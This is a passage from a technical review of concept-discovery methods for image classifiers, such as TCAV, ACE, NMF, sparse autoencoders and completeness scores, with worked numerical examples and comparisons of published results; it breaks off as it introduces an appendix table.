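The equation in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) makes it easier to see what each vector measures. It splits an activation $x$ into a part that carries the concept and a part that does not:

$$x = \alpha s + \beta d$$

The signal direction $s$ represents the concept, and $\alpha$ grows as the concept becomes more evident. The distractor direction $d$ represents noise and anything else unrelated to the concept, and $\beta$ varies in the same way whether or not the concept is present. In the example, the signal that distinguishes grass from stripes is (0, 1) and the distractor is (1, 0). Grass has $\alpha = 5$ and stripes have $\alpha = 2$, while $\beta$ ranges from 6 to 8 in both clusters.

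Averaging the activations of a cluster averages both the signal and the distractor, so the centre keeps the distractor. The grass centre contains 5 units of signal and 7 of distractor. Subtracting from the centre the mean of a group with the same average $\beta$ cancels the distractor and leaves a multiple of $s$.

Training a separator instead finds the direction in which the two groups are easiest to tell apart. This direction has to avoid the distractor, because variation along $d$ blurs the groups together. If $s$ and $d$ are at right angles, as they are here, the separator points along $s$. Otherwise, avoiding the distractor turns it away from $s$ too.

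Suppose, for instance, that brighter lighting raises both filters equally, so that $d$ is (1, 1). With the same values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the striped segments lie at (6, 8), (7, 9) and (8, 10), and the grassy ones at (6, 11), (7, 12) and (8, 13). The difference of means is still (0, 3), but the boundary with the widest margin now runs diagonally between the two groups, and its perpendicular on the grass side is (−1, 1). If the class score is the first coordinate plus half the second, moving from the average striped segment to the average grassy one raises the score by 1.5. The derivative along the difference of means is correctly positive. The derivative along the separator is negative because the separator's first component is negative, even though stripes and grass have the same average in the first filter.

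*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this failure with a simulated classifier that ignores the concept. When they rotated the distractor, the derivative along the difference of means stayed at zero. The derivative along the separator varied with the angle, so unrelated variation in the data could make an irrelevant concept look helpful or harmful.

They also tested real networks on three image collections to which they had added known concepts, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They judged each vector by how close it was to the change in activation between versions of an image with and without the concept. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this change than the separator was, while the separator was better at telling the two groups of images apart. This test somewhat favours the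 difference of means, because averaging such changes produces a difference of means. But it is fair for TCAV, which is supposed to show what happens when a little more of the concept is added.

Their experiment with synthetic birds is less open to this objection. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as the beak or wings, and all other parts varied at random. A network could recognise a class only by its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet, differences of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while separators gave scores closer to 0.5. In the third network, ResNet18, every method gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible.

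*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) provides further support. It describes a family of vectors with one adjustable parameter. One setting gives a separator, and another gives the difference of means. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird images, results improved steadily as the vector moved towards the difference of means.

Pahde and colleagues suggest that separators may still be better for detecting whether an image contains a concept, since they are designed to tell two groups apart. But TCAV does not use the vector for detection, so on this evidence ACE would do better with the difference of means, at least where unrelated variation is strong.

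The difference of means also has a weakness, because it cancels only what both groups have in common on average. In ACE it would therefore retain the grey padding, as a trained CAV may. ABC has no padding, but it compares close-up patches with random images, so a vector meant for "wheel" may also contain some "close-up".

### When the three vectors agree

The raw centre and the difference of means point in the same direction if the comparison images' activations average to zero, or if their average lies on the line through the origin and the centre, but not beyond the centre. Neither is likely in most convolutional networks, because their layers usually replace negative values with zero. The resulting activation vectors have no negative entries, so no two can be more than 90 degrees apart, and their average over many images is well away from zero. We should therefore expect high cosine similarities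 between centres, even for unrelated concepts.

Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when the separator and the difference of means agree. Their method, FastCAV, averages all the activations, both of concept images and of random ones, and takes the vector from this overall mean to the mean of the concept images. That vector has the same direction as the difference of means. They compare it with Fisher's discriminant, a classical way of separating two groups, whose direction is

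$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c - \mu_r)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the means of the concept and random images and $\Sigma$ describes how activations scatter around the mean of their own group. If they scatter equally in all directions, $\Sigma$ has no effect on the direction and only the difference of means remains.

A support vector machine, a widely used linear classifier, sets its boundary using only the examples closest to that boundary, called support vectors. Its direction is the one Fisher's discriminant would give for those examples alone. When the layer has far more dimensions than there are examples, most examples become support vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues used 60 concept images and 60 random ones, while the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 has 100,352 dimensions.

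Schmalwasser and colleagues call their assumptions strong, and the scatter assumption is the hardest to accept. In the diagonal example, lighting moved every segment along one line, which was enough to give the two vectors opposite signs. They nevertheless report that FastCAV produced similar vectors and that ACE led to equivalent insights with either calculation, with an average speed-up of 46 times. This agreement makes the faster method attractive, but it does not show that either vector points along the concept, because both methods compare the same segments with the same random images and could share an error.

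The separator also has settings that the difference of means lacks. Pahde and colleagues found that the separator can change with the random seed and with how strongly training penalises large weights, especially when examples are scarce, and ACE has at most 40 per concept.

### What k-means assumes about concepts

All of these vectors are computed after clustering, so a better vector cannot fix a cluster that does not match a concept. K-means assumes that each segment shows exactly one concept and that all examples of a concept lie close to a single point.

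Real segments often show more than one concept. If a segment is half stripes and half grass, its activation might be near (7, 3.5), equally far from both centres, but k-means has to assign it to one of them. If there are many such segments, they may form a third cluster that looks like a separate concept. Fel and colleagues identify this as ACE's main limitation, because a single centre cannot express a combination of concepts the way CRAFT's weighted sums can.

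A concept can also be present to different degrees. A photograph may show stripes faintly or in strong contrast, and if the activation grows with the contrast, striped segments form a long streak instead of a round cluster. Suppose the striped segments in the first example lie at (1, 2), (7, 2) and (13, 2), and the grassy ones at (1, 5), (7, 5) and (13, 5). A horizontal line still separates stripes from grass, but this split gives a total squared distance of 144, compared with 49.5 if the two segments on the left form one cluster and the other four form the second. K-means minimises this total, so it produces one cluster of faint patterns and another of stronger ones, each with both stripes and grass.

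ACE identifies concepts by their position in latent space but tests them as directions, and the two can disagree. For example, an activation of (14, 4) has the same direction as the stripes centre at (7, 2) and twice the strength, but it is 7.3 units from that centre and only 3 units from the grass centre.

Trimming distant segments makes the mismatch worse. Ghorbani and colleagues reason that a segment far from its centre is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to form a cluster. But if a concept forms a streak, the distant segments include its strongest examples. Losing them could matter, because Goldberg and colleagues found that the most reliable sign of a concept is in the 5 to 10 per cent of its examples with the highest activation along the concept vector. They studied transformers, so the finding may not apply to the convolutional networks that ACE was built for.

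The vectors also depend on the chosen number of clusters. With one cluster, the first example has a single centre at (7, 3.5), and with six, every segment is its own concept. ABC tries different numbers of concepts and keeps the number for which patches in the same concept are most alike on average. The user doesn't have to choose the number, but this method, like ABC's rule for discarding concepts, favours uniform concepts.

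Using k-means assumes that image regions with nearby activations look similar to people. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 and chose "mixed_8" as the best compromise between textures and objects. They acknowledge that ACE depends "above all" on how reliably the network measures similarity. Differences in scale between filters can make distance a poor measure of similarity. Euclidean distance uses the raw activation values, so if one filter's values vary a thousand times more than the others', that filter almost entirely determines the clusters, whether or not what it detects matters to people.

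### What centring would repair

Centring means subtracting the average activation from every activation before treating centres as vectors. In the stripes and grass example, the average of all six segments is (7, 3.5). After subtraction, the stripes centre is at (0, −1.5) and the grass centre is at (0, 1.5). The score rises along the stripes vector and falls along the grass vector, as in the direct comparison. Centring requires only an average and a subtraction, so there is little reason to use raw centres as directions.

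Centring the activations would also make cosine similarities more informative. Every striped segment in the example has a cosine of at least 0.90 with every grassy one. ABC discards a concept as incoherent if the average cosine between its patches is below 0.5. With uncentred activations, a complete mixture of striped and grassy segments would pass this test.

But a centred vector depends on which other segments are in the data. If we add three sky segments with a centre at (1, 8) to the example, the overall average becomes (5, 5). The centred grass vector is now (2, 0), and the score rises along it, although only the average has changed. In ACE, the average would mainly represent the small patches that make up most of the segments. Subtracting the average of random images instead would give the vector that ABC uses. Whoever centres the data has to choose which average to subtract, and should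 report that choice with the scores.

Centring does not fix the clusters, because it shifts all points by the same amount and k-means depends only on the distances between them. Mixed segments and streaks remain a problem, as do differences in scale between filters. Dividing each filter's values by their typical size addresses the differences in scale. Pahde and colleagues found that such scaling brought separators closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was closer than the separators with every kind of preprocessing they tried.

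### Trees of centres

Hierarchical clustering does not require the user to choose the number of clusters in advance. The common version starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left. The merges form a tree, which the user can read at any level. For example, ACE's three ocean surfaces could appear as branches of one "ocean" cluster.

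Neural-Backed Decision Trees use the centres in such a tree as concept vectors, but they cluster classes instead of image segments. Each class starts as the vector of weights that the network's last layer uses to calculate its score. The method merges classes with similar weights and gives each new node the average of the weight vectors below it. A node above "cat" and "dog" might stand for "pet" or "animal". To classify an image, the method starts at the top of the tree, takes the dot product of the image's activation with each branch's vector, and follows the branch with the higher result.

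The objections to raw centres are weaker here. The averaged vectors are weights, which are already directions that raise a class score, whereas a segment's activation is a position. The choice between two branches also depends only on the difference between their vectors, because anything the vectors share adds the same amount to both results.

The tree still eventually merges all the clusters, whether or not they belong together. In the stripes and grass example, the parent of the two clusters would have its centre at (7, 3.5), where there is no segment. The names of the upper nodes are therefore guesses. A node above "cat" and "dog" could just as well represent fur or indoor scenes, and to find out, a user would have to test it on other images that have only one of these features.

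## Clustering compared with other ways of decomposing activations

K-means assigns each image region to one cluster, whereas CRAFT describes each region as a weighted sum of concepts. Fel and colleagues show in their 2023 paper on unifying concept extraction that clustering and its main alternatives solve the same problem under different constraints.

### One formula, four constraints

Take the activations of $n$ image regions and stack them in a matrix $A$, with one row per region and one column per filter. The aim is to approximate $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices:

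$$\min_{U,V} \lVert A - UV^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $V$ are $k$ concept vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$, which form the dictionary. Each row of $U$ holds the weights for one region, so the activations of region $i$ are rebuilt as $a_i \approx u_{i1}v_1 + \dots + u_{ik}v_k$. The expression to minimise is the total squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations.

**K-means** restricts each row of $U$ to a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each reconstructed activation is then one of the concept vectors, and the error is the squared distance to it. Summed over all regions, this error is the k-means objective $\phi$, so the columns of $V$ are the cluster centres.

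**Principal component analysis (PCA)** requires concept vectors of length one at right angles to each other ($V^{\top}V = I$) and lets the weights be any numbers, including negative ones. No other set of $k$ vectors gives a smaller error. Requiring right angles doesn't increase the error, because any $k$ vectors can be replaced by perpendicular ones that produce the same sums. But perpendicular vectors may describe the network poorly, because related concepts need not be stored at right angles. Fel and colleagues add that PCA finds directions in which activations vary, so it may miss a dog's head if every photograph of the class "dog" contains one.

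**Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF)** allows no negative entries in $U$ or $V$. Concepts can therefore be added but not subtracted, which encourages the method to build a region out of parts. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (ICE; Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) applies NMF to every position of a network's last activation maps. CRAFT applies NMF to crops, after averaging each crop's activation over all positions.

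**Sparse autoencoders** calculate the weights with a small neural network and allow at most $K$ nonzero weights in each row. The dictionary can hold thousands of vectors because each region uses only a few. K-means is the extreme case, where each region has one active concept and its weight is always 1.

### A crop with a wheel and a road

Suppose a layer has three filters. A crop of a wheel has the activation (4, 0, 1), and a crop of road has (0, 3, 1). A crop of a wheel on a road has the sum of these activations, (4, 3, 2).

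With two clusters, k-means groups the third crop with the wheel, the closer of the other two crops, and puts their centre at (4, 1.5, 1.5). It reconstructs both crops as this point, which adds half of the road's activation to the wheel by itself and removes half of it from the wheel on the road.

NMF can use (4, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) as its concept vectors. It then gives the third crop a weight of 1 on each vector and reconstructs all three activations exactly.

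PCA, applied without subtracting the average, also rebuilds them exactly, but its vectors are about (0.80, 0.48, 0.36) and (0.56, −0.82, −0.13). The first blends wheel and road, and the second is roughly wheel minus road. PCA cannot return the wheel and road vectors because they are not at right angles to each other.

A third cluster would let k-means fit this example too, by treating "wheel on road" as its own concept. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows, since ten concepts that can appear in any combination would need 1,023 clusters.

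### The comparison on real networks

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the second-to-last layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. ImageNet has only about 1,300 photographs per class, so the figure presumably counts crops. To measure instability, they extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired up the resulting vectors and compared their directions. The results for ResNet50 were:

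| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Share of weights that are zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The three methods came in the same order on both measures for the other two networks, EfficientNetV2 and MobileNetV2.

The constraints determine the order of the reconstruction errors, so only the size of the gaps between them is informative. PCA has the smallest possible error by definition. When activations are non-negative, cluster centres are too, so every k-means solution also satisfies the constraints of NMF. The error of the best NMF solution therefore cannot be larger than that of the best k-means solution with the same number of concepts. NMF comes close to the minimum error, while assigning each region to one concept, as k-means does, raises the error noticeably.

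Fel and colleagues recommend NMF as the best compromise. For ResNet50, this means preferring a smaller error to greater stability. They also measured how well the rebuilt activations match the overall distribution of the originals and how far they lie from real activations. K-means and NMF tied on both measures for ResNet50, but NMF matched the distribution better on the other two networks.

Zhang and colleagues tested what gets lost more directly, by feeding the rebuilt activations into the rest of the network and checking how often it predicted the same class as before and how much the class score changed. They tested all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF did almost as well, and k-means did worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 per cent for PCA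 and NMF.

These experiments tested k-means, not ACE itself. Zhang and colleagues clustered positions in the activation maps and assumed that the result would resemble ACE's, but they left out ACE's segmentation, trimming and filtering, and its trained CAVs. The comparisons show what is lost when each region can have only one concept, but not whether the 40 segments that an ACE user sees are less meaningful than CRAFT's crops.

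This kind of test is also hard to run on ACE, because a discarded segment has no weights from which to rebuild its activation. ICE keeps every position and can calculate its reconstruction error exactly. In networks that average the final feature maps and then apply a single linear layer, the class score is the sum of the concepts' contributions, the reconstruction error's contribution and a constant.

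### Whether centres are as stable as they look

K-means' main advantage in the table is its low instability. The measure is based on cosine similarity and is presumably one minus the cosine, since lower values are better. Matched centres from different subsets would then have an average cosine similarity of 0.92.

This might overstate how well the concepts agree, since even the centres of unrelated concepts tend to point in similar directions. Each centre can be written as $c + d$, where $c$ is the average activation that all centres share and $d$ is what distinguishes this one. If $c$ is three times as long as $d$ and at right angles to it, two centres whose distinguishing parts are orthogonal still have a cosine of 0.9. Two runs could therefore find completely different concepts and look almost as stable as k-means does in the table. PCA's agreement is not inflated in this way, because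 its components are at right angles to each other and cannot all point towards $c$.

This is an inference from the geometry, not a finding by Fel and colleagues. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) address a similar problem in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which describes each model by 50 dimensions, each a list of non-negative numbers with one entry per image. They note that any two such lists have some positive cosine similarity even if they are unrelated, and they correct for this by shuffling the images and measuring how much similarity remains by chance. Concept vectors have one entry per filter rather than one per image, so the correction does not carry over directly. A simple check for cluster centres would be to report the cosine similarity of randomly paired centres next to that of matched ones, or to centre the activations first.

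### Completeness

A small reconstruction error does not mean that the concepts matter to the network. In an example from Fel and colleagues, rebuilding the activations for photographs of a St Bernard may require a grass concept even if the network can recognise the dog without it.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed measuring whether a set of concepts is sufficient for the network's predictions. Their completeness score is calculated in three steps:

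1. For each part of an image, take the dot product of its activation with every concept vector, and set values below a threshold to zero. After rescaling, this gives the image's concept scores, $v_c(x)$.
2. Train a small network $g$ to turn the concept scores back into an activation.
3. Feed that activation into the remaining layers $h$ of the original network $f$ and record the accuracy.

The score compares this accuracy with that of the original network, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, $a_r$, from both:

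$$\eta_f = \frac{\sup_g P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\right] - a_r}{P\left[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\right] - a_r}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label, and $\sup_g$ means the best possible choice of $g$. If a network with ten classes is 90 per cent accurate and its concepts alone give 70 per cent accuracy, completeness is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues argue that a list of concepts with high TCAV scores can be far from complete. They imagine a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of $m$ concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so completeness is 0 until the last concept is added, which raises it to 1.

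TCAV would discard every concept here, although the prediction depends on each one. Increasing a concept raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, depending on the other concepts, so each concept gets a TCAV score of about 0.5 and fails the significance test.

Completeness is also limited because it measures what information the concepts carry, not how the network uses it. If there are as many independent vectors as filters, $g$ could recover the whole activation, except what the threshold removes, even if the vectors were random. A completeness score therefore means little unless the number of concepts is known. The score also compares accuracies, so the concepts could count as complete even if the rebuilt network made different mistakes from the original. ICE's test avoids this by checking whether individual predictions stay the same.

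Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. They train the concept vectors together with $g$ so that the correct class can be recovered, and add a term that favors vectors close to image patches and different from each other. They then divide the completeness score among the concepts with Shapley values, which average each concept's contribution over every possible combination of the others.

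### Concepts as subspaces

A single vector may be too narrow to represent a concept. For example, a wheel seen from the side may produce quite different activations from a wheel seen from the front. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, therefore define a concept as a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of several basis vectors. HU-MCD builds on their method.

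MCD replaces k-means with sparse subspace clustering, which expresses each activation as a weighted sum of as few other activations as possible and groups those that appear in each other's sums. For example, the activation (8, 0, 2) is twice the wheel's (4, 0, 1), so the two belong together however far apart they are. This avoids k-means's problem with concepts that vary in strength. PCA within each group then gives the basis vectors.

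In the last layer, the network calculates a class score as the dot product of the activation $\varphi$ with a list of weights $w$, plus a constant. MCD splits $\varphi$ into one part $\varphi^l$ for each concept $l$ and a remainder that lies at right angles to all of the concepts. The contributions add up to the score:

$$\varphi \cdot w = \sum_l \varphi^l \cdot w + \varphi^{\perp} \cdot w$$

Vielhaben and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the explanation is faithful to the model. But the equation would hold for badly chosen subspaces too, since the remainder absorbs whatever they miss. The size of the remainder is more informative. Their completeness score measures it on the weights:

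$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2}$$

where $w^{\perp}$ is the part of $w$ outside all the concepts. Despite its name, this is a different quantity from the score that Yeh and colleagues defined. It requires no extra training and no labelled images, but a direction can count towards it even if hardly any photograph activates it.

For ten ImageNet classes and a version of ResNet50, Vielhaben and colleagues counted how many concepts each method needed to reach a score of 0.5:

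| Method | Concepts needed | Average dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| K-means, then PCA within each cluster | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| PCA alone | 146.7 | 1 |

Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that MCD is far more concise than PCA, which needs 30 times as many concepts. But MCD with sparse subspace clustering uses more dimensions in total, roughly 210 (4.8 concepts × 44.2 dimensions) compared with about 147 for PCA. It needs fewer concepts because each one spans many dimensions. A few large concepts may well suit a reader better than 147 separate directions, but only if all 44 dimensions of a concept belong to something recognisable. The researchers acknowledge that a single huge concept would score best for conciseness, and they judged the k-means concepts too broad to tell apart.

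A score of 0.5 is still well above chance. The layer has 2,048 dimensions, so 210 random ones would cover about 10 per cent of the squared weights on average.

The score also depends on how the network was trained. With five concepts for the class "beach wagon", it was 0.89 for the original ResNet50 and 0.49 for the same architecture trained with a newer procedure. A low score may therefore result from a network that spreads its evidence widely rather than from a poor mining method.

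### When mined concepts can be correct at all

A dictionary can be stable and complete and still contain the wrong concepts. Suppose that in the three-filter example every photograph of a wheel also shows road, and the activations are (0, 3, 1), (4, 3, 2) and (4, 6, 3). The vectors for wheel and road reconstruct all three exactly, but so do the vectors for road and "wheel on road", (4, 3, 2). Both dictionaries satisfy the constraints of NMF, and the one with the mixed concept needs fewer non-zero weights, so these activations give no reason to prefer the pure wheel.

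Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out when a method can be proved to find the right answer. They assume that a list of components $z$, such as a bird's wingspan and beak length, determines each image. The network turns the image into an activation $e = Dz$, where $D$ is an unknown invertible matrix that mixes the components. A mining method returns a matrix $M$ with one concept vector per row. It identifies the components if, for every image,

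$$Me = PSz$$

where $P$ only changes the order of the components and $S$ only their scale. Each mined concept then tracks exactly one component.

PCA achieves this if the components are uncorrelated, have different variances and are stored at right angles. If two components have the same variance, PCA cannot distinguish them from a rotated pair. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. It works for any invertible $D$ if the components are independent and at most one is normally distributed. The second condition is needed because a cloud of normally distributed points can look the same after rotation.

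Concepts in photographs are rarely independent. Leemann and colleagues show an example in which a network classified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Most jack-o'-lanterns in the training data have dark backgrounds, so a method that relies on concepts being independent may have trouble separating the lantern from the dark background.

Leemann and colleagues' own two methods use pixels instead of statistics. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that each component changes a different set of pixels, as a bird's head and legs do, and searches for concept vectors that respond to separate areas of the image. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allows the areas to overlap but requires the changes to be orthogonal, with a further condition on the relative sizes of the changes. Both methods work for correlated components, but they assume that the network ignores every change in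 the image that does not come from a component. Leemann and colleagues concede that real images rarely meet such requirements strictly.

They also trained a classifier on pictures of coloured geometric shapes with six known components, and scored each method from 0 to 1 on how well its concepts matched those components one to one. When the components were independent, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37. When floor and background colour were correlated, DMA scored highest (0.39), ahead of PCA (0.37) and ICA (0.31). A perfect score is usually impossible because networks do not store components in a strictly linear way, but these scores are low for such simple images.

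Leemann and colleagues note that ACE has no such guarantee. Cluster centres also do not fit their definition well. If stripes and grass can each be present or absent, four well-separated clusters would correspond to the four combinations. K-means might return the same four centres every time, but none of them would represent stripes regardless of the background.

### Sparse autoencoders for vision models

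ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually build a separate dictionary for each class. Sparse autoencoders make it practical to build a single dictionary for all classes. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained them on activations from several vision models, including DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without class labels. DINOv2 produces an activation for each small patch of an image, so the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs yielded more than 250 million activations.

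A sparse autoencoder multiplies an activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result and sets most of the results to zero. The TopK version keeps only the $K$ largest. The resulting values are the weights in $U$, which the autoencoder uses to rebuild the activation from the dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary and the learned weights together to reduce the reconstruction error.

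With 2,000 concepts, the TopK autoencoder accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 67.4 and 55.5 per cent for two variants of NMF that can handle negative activations. But the autoencoder's dictionary varied much more between runs. Fel and colleagues trained it four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. When they matched the concepts between runs as closely as possible, the average cosine was 0.54, compared with about 0.93 for the NMF variants. For the second most important "rabbit" concept, the closest match in another run had a cosine of 0.58. They suggest, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a new run and half are replaced, but an average of 0.54 could also mean that most concepts change partly.

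Their remedy uses cluster centres. They first run k-means on all the activations, with 32,000 clusters, and then require every concept vector to be a weighted average of the centres:

$$D = WC$$

In this formula, $D$ is the dictionary, $C$ contains the centres, and each row of $W$ has non-negative weights that add up to 1. The autoencoder builds each concept vector as a weighted average of the centres, instead of treating the centres themselves as concepts. This keeps the vectors among the data, whereas those in an ordinary autoencoder can point anywhere, including where there are no activations. A relaxed version, RA-SAE, lets each vector deviate slightly from its average. It accounted for 89.3 per cent of the variance, almost as much as the TopK version, and its stability was 0.93.

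Some of this stability may simply come from how the runs were initialised. In the published code, each concept vector starts as a k-means centre. If all four runs used the same centres, they started from the same dictionary, and some agreement in their results would be expected. Repeating the k-means step with a new seed for each run would be a stricter test.

The experiment also gives some evidence on whether a shared component inflates stability. Fel and colleagues standardised the activations first, which normally removes the average. Their measure of how concentrated each dictionary is can be used to calculate that the most widely shared direction makes up about 17 per cent of the squared length of an average RA-SAE vector. Two vectors with only that direction in common would have a cosine of about 0.17, so a single shared direction cannot explain a stability of 0.93. It remains unclear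 whether a shared component inflated the 2023 figures, because the 2025 table has no entry for plain k-means.

Another of their tests does include K-means. They made collages of four objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as different gems, and set the number of concepts equal to the number of objects. They then measured how accurately the best concept for each object indicated whether it was present. K-means averaged 77 per cent, ordinary autoencoders 80 to 83 per cent, and the versions built from centres about 95 per cent.

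The 77 per cent is only 10 points above what a concept would score by never activating, because each of the 12 objects is missing from two thirds of the collages. K-means has little room to improve on that 67 per cent baseline. If it assigns each collage to one of 12 equally large clusters, a cluster contains a twelfth of the collages, while each object appears in a third of all collages. Even a cluster in which every collage shows the object therefore misses three quarters of the object's appearances, which limits accuracy to 75 per cent.

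Building concepts from averages could in principle preserve mixtures. If every wheel in the data stands on a road, every average of those wheels' activations also includes road. Subtracting the overall average can help separate them. For the activations (0, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 2), the average is (2, 3, 1.5), and subtracting it from the second leaves (2, 0, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the pure wheel. This works because both activations contain the same amount of road, and it would fail if wheels tended to come with more road.

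The 2026 study by Mahner and colleagues raises a further doubt about judging dictionaries by reconstruction error. For each of 162 vision models, they calculated the similarity between every pair of 22,248 object images and applied a form of NMF to the results. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Human raters found no common theme in 78 per cent of the dimensions that were most specific to one model, compared with 4 per cent of those that recurred most widely. Yet the two kinds contributed about equally to reconstructing a model's similarities.

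## Experiments that remove or insert mined concepts

A TCAV score predicts how a class score would respond to a tiny change in an activation. Researchers can test more directly whether a network uses a concept by hiding the parts of an image that show the concept and checking whether the network still recognises the class. They can also show the network only those parts on a blank image. If a network recognises police vans by their lettering, it should fail to recognise a van when the lettering is hidden, and it might still recognise one when only the lettering is shown.

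Deletion and insertion can give different results for the same concept. Suppose a network can recognise a police van from either the lettering or a blue stripe. Hiding the lettering changes nothing while the stripe remains, even though the network can recognise the van when only the lettering is shown. Researchers therefore usually delete concepts cumulatively, starting with the most important, and record the accuracy after each step. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

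### Smallest sufficient and smallest destroying concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two measures that Dabkowski and Gal had designed for pixels. The smallest sufficient concepts are the smallest set of concepts from which the network can still predict the class. The smallest destroying concepts are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

Ghorbani et al. tested ACE on 1,000 random validation images from the 100 ImageNet classes they had explained. They cut each image into segments at several resolutions, as ACE does, and assigned every segment to the concept whose examples had the most similar activations. They then added or removed concepts in order of TCAV score. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. Adding the top five to an empty image brought accuracy to "within 80%" of the original,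 which presumably means 80 per cent of it.

The experiment doesn't identify the smallest sets, because it follows a single ranking of the concepts, and a class with 15 concepts has 32,767 possible combinations. Five is therefore an upper limit, and two or three might be enough with a better ranking. The result comes closer than a TCAV score to showing that these concepts are necessary for the network's predictions, but only for all five together.

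Removing five concepts may also hide much of the photograph, which could itself lower the network's accuracy. Suppose a class has 20 concepts of equal area, so that five account for a quarter of the segments at each resolution. Every pixel belongs to three segments, one per resolution. If all three always belong to the same concept, removing five concepts hides 25 per cent of the image. If the assignments are independent and hiding any one of the three segments hides the pixel, the share is 58 per cent (1 − 0.75³).

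Ghorbani and colleagues therefore also plotted the results for concepts in random and in reverse order. The gap between these curves and the main one is better evidence for the ranking than the 80 per cent figures. But the gap still doesn't separate importance from area, since removing a concept that covers half the picture would reduce accuracy more than removing a small one, even if the network treated all regions alike.

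### Stitching concepts together

In another experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues made 100 images per class by placing examples of the class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80 per cent of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra and liner, and more than 40 per cent for over half of the classes. These rates are far above chance, which is 0.1 per cent for 1,000 classes, although the paper gives it as 0.001 per cent.

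This is strong evidence that the network can recognise some classes from local patterns without their normal arrangement. For example, it classified patches of zebra skin scattered over an empty background as "zebra". Ghorbani and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and that a classifier that ignores the arrangement of an image's parts can do surprisingly well.

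The stitching result is weaker evidence for the ranking of concepts. Four unimportant concepts from the same class might also produce many correct classifications, and stitching together the lowest-ranked ones would have shown whether they do. Some segments may also contain most of an object, because ACE's coarsest segmentation divides a photograph into only about 15 pieces. And if the examples came from the discovery images, which belong to the training set, the network had already been trained on these exact patches with the correct label.

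### Later comparisons with ACE

Grobrügge and colleagues compared ACE with MCD and their own method, HU-MCD, on ResNet50, using 50 validation images from each of ten ImageNet classes. To keep the averages meaningful, they removed or inserted only concepts present in at least 75 per cent of the images. HU-MCD did best on deletion. On insertion it matched or beat MCD, while ACE was close to random.

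The experiments differ in the network, the classes and the measurement, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with ACE's original ones. Ghorbani and colleagues measured accuracy against the number of concepts removed or inserted, whereas Grobrügge and colleagues plotted it against the share of pixels hidden. Five large concepts can restore most of the accuracy but still restore little for each pixel they reveal. Grobrügge and colleagues also point out that insertion is the harder test because it starts from a fully masked image.

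Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, tested concepts without hiding any pixels. Their method, also called FACE, adds a second term to the error that non-negative matrix factorization minimises:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UV^{\top} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(UV^{\top})\right)$$

Here $h$ gives the class probabilities that the rest of the network calculates from an activation, KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The factorization therefore has to preserve the network's predictions as well as its activations.

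To delete a concept, Bhusal and colleagues set its weights in $U$ to zero, rebuild the activations and pass them through the rest of the network. If $p_j$ is the accuracy after removing the $j$ most important of $r$ concepts, the deletion score is

$$\frac{1}{r+1} \sum_{j=1}^{r} (p_0 - p_j)$$

The insertion score is the average height of the accuracy curve as the concepts are added back. Higher is better for both the deletion and insertion scores. With 25 concepts, the deletion score is 0.5 if accuracy falls in a straight line from 100 per cent to zero, and 0.96 if removing the first concept reduces accuracy to zero.

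An appendix compares four methods on ResNet-34, using 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes and images from five classes of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes:

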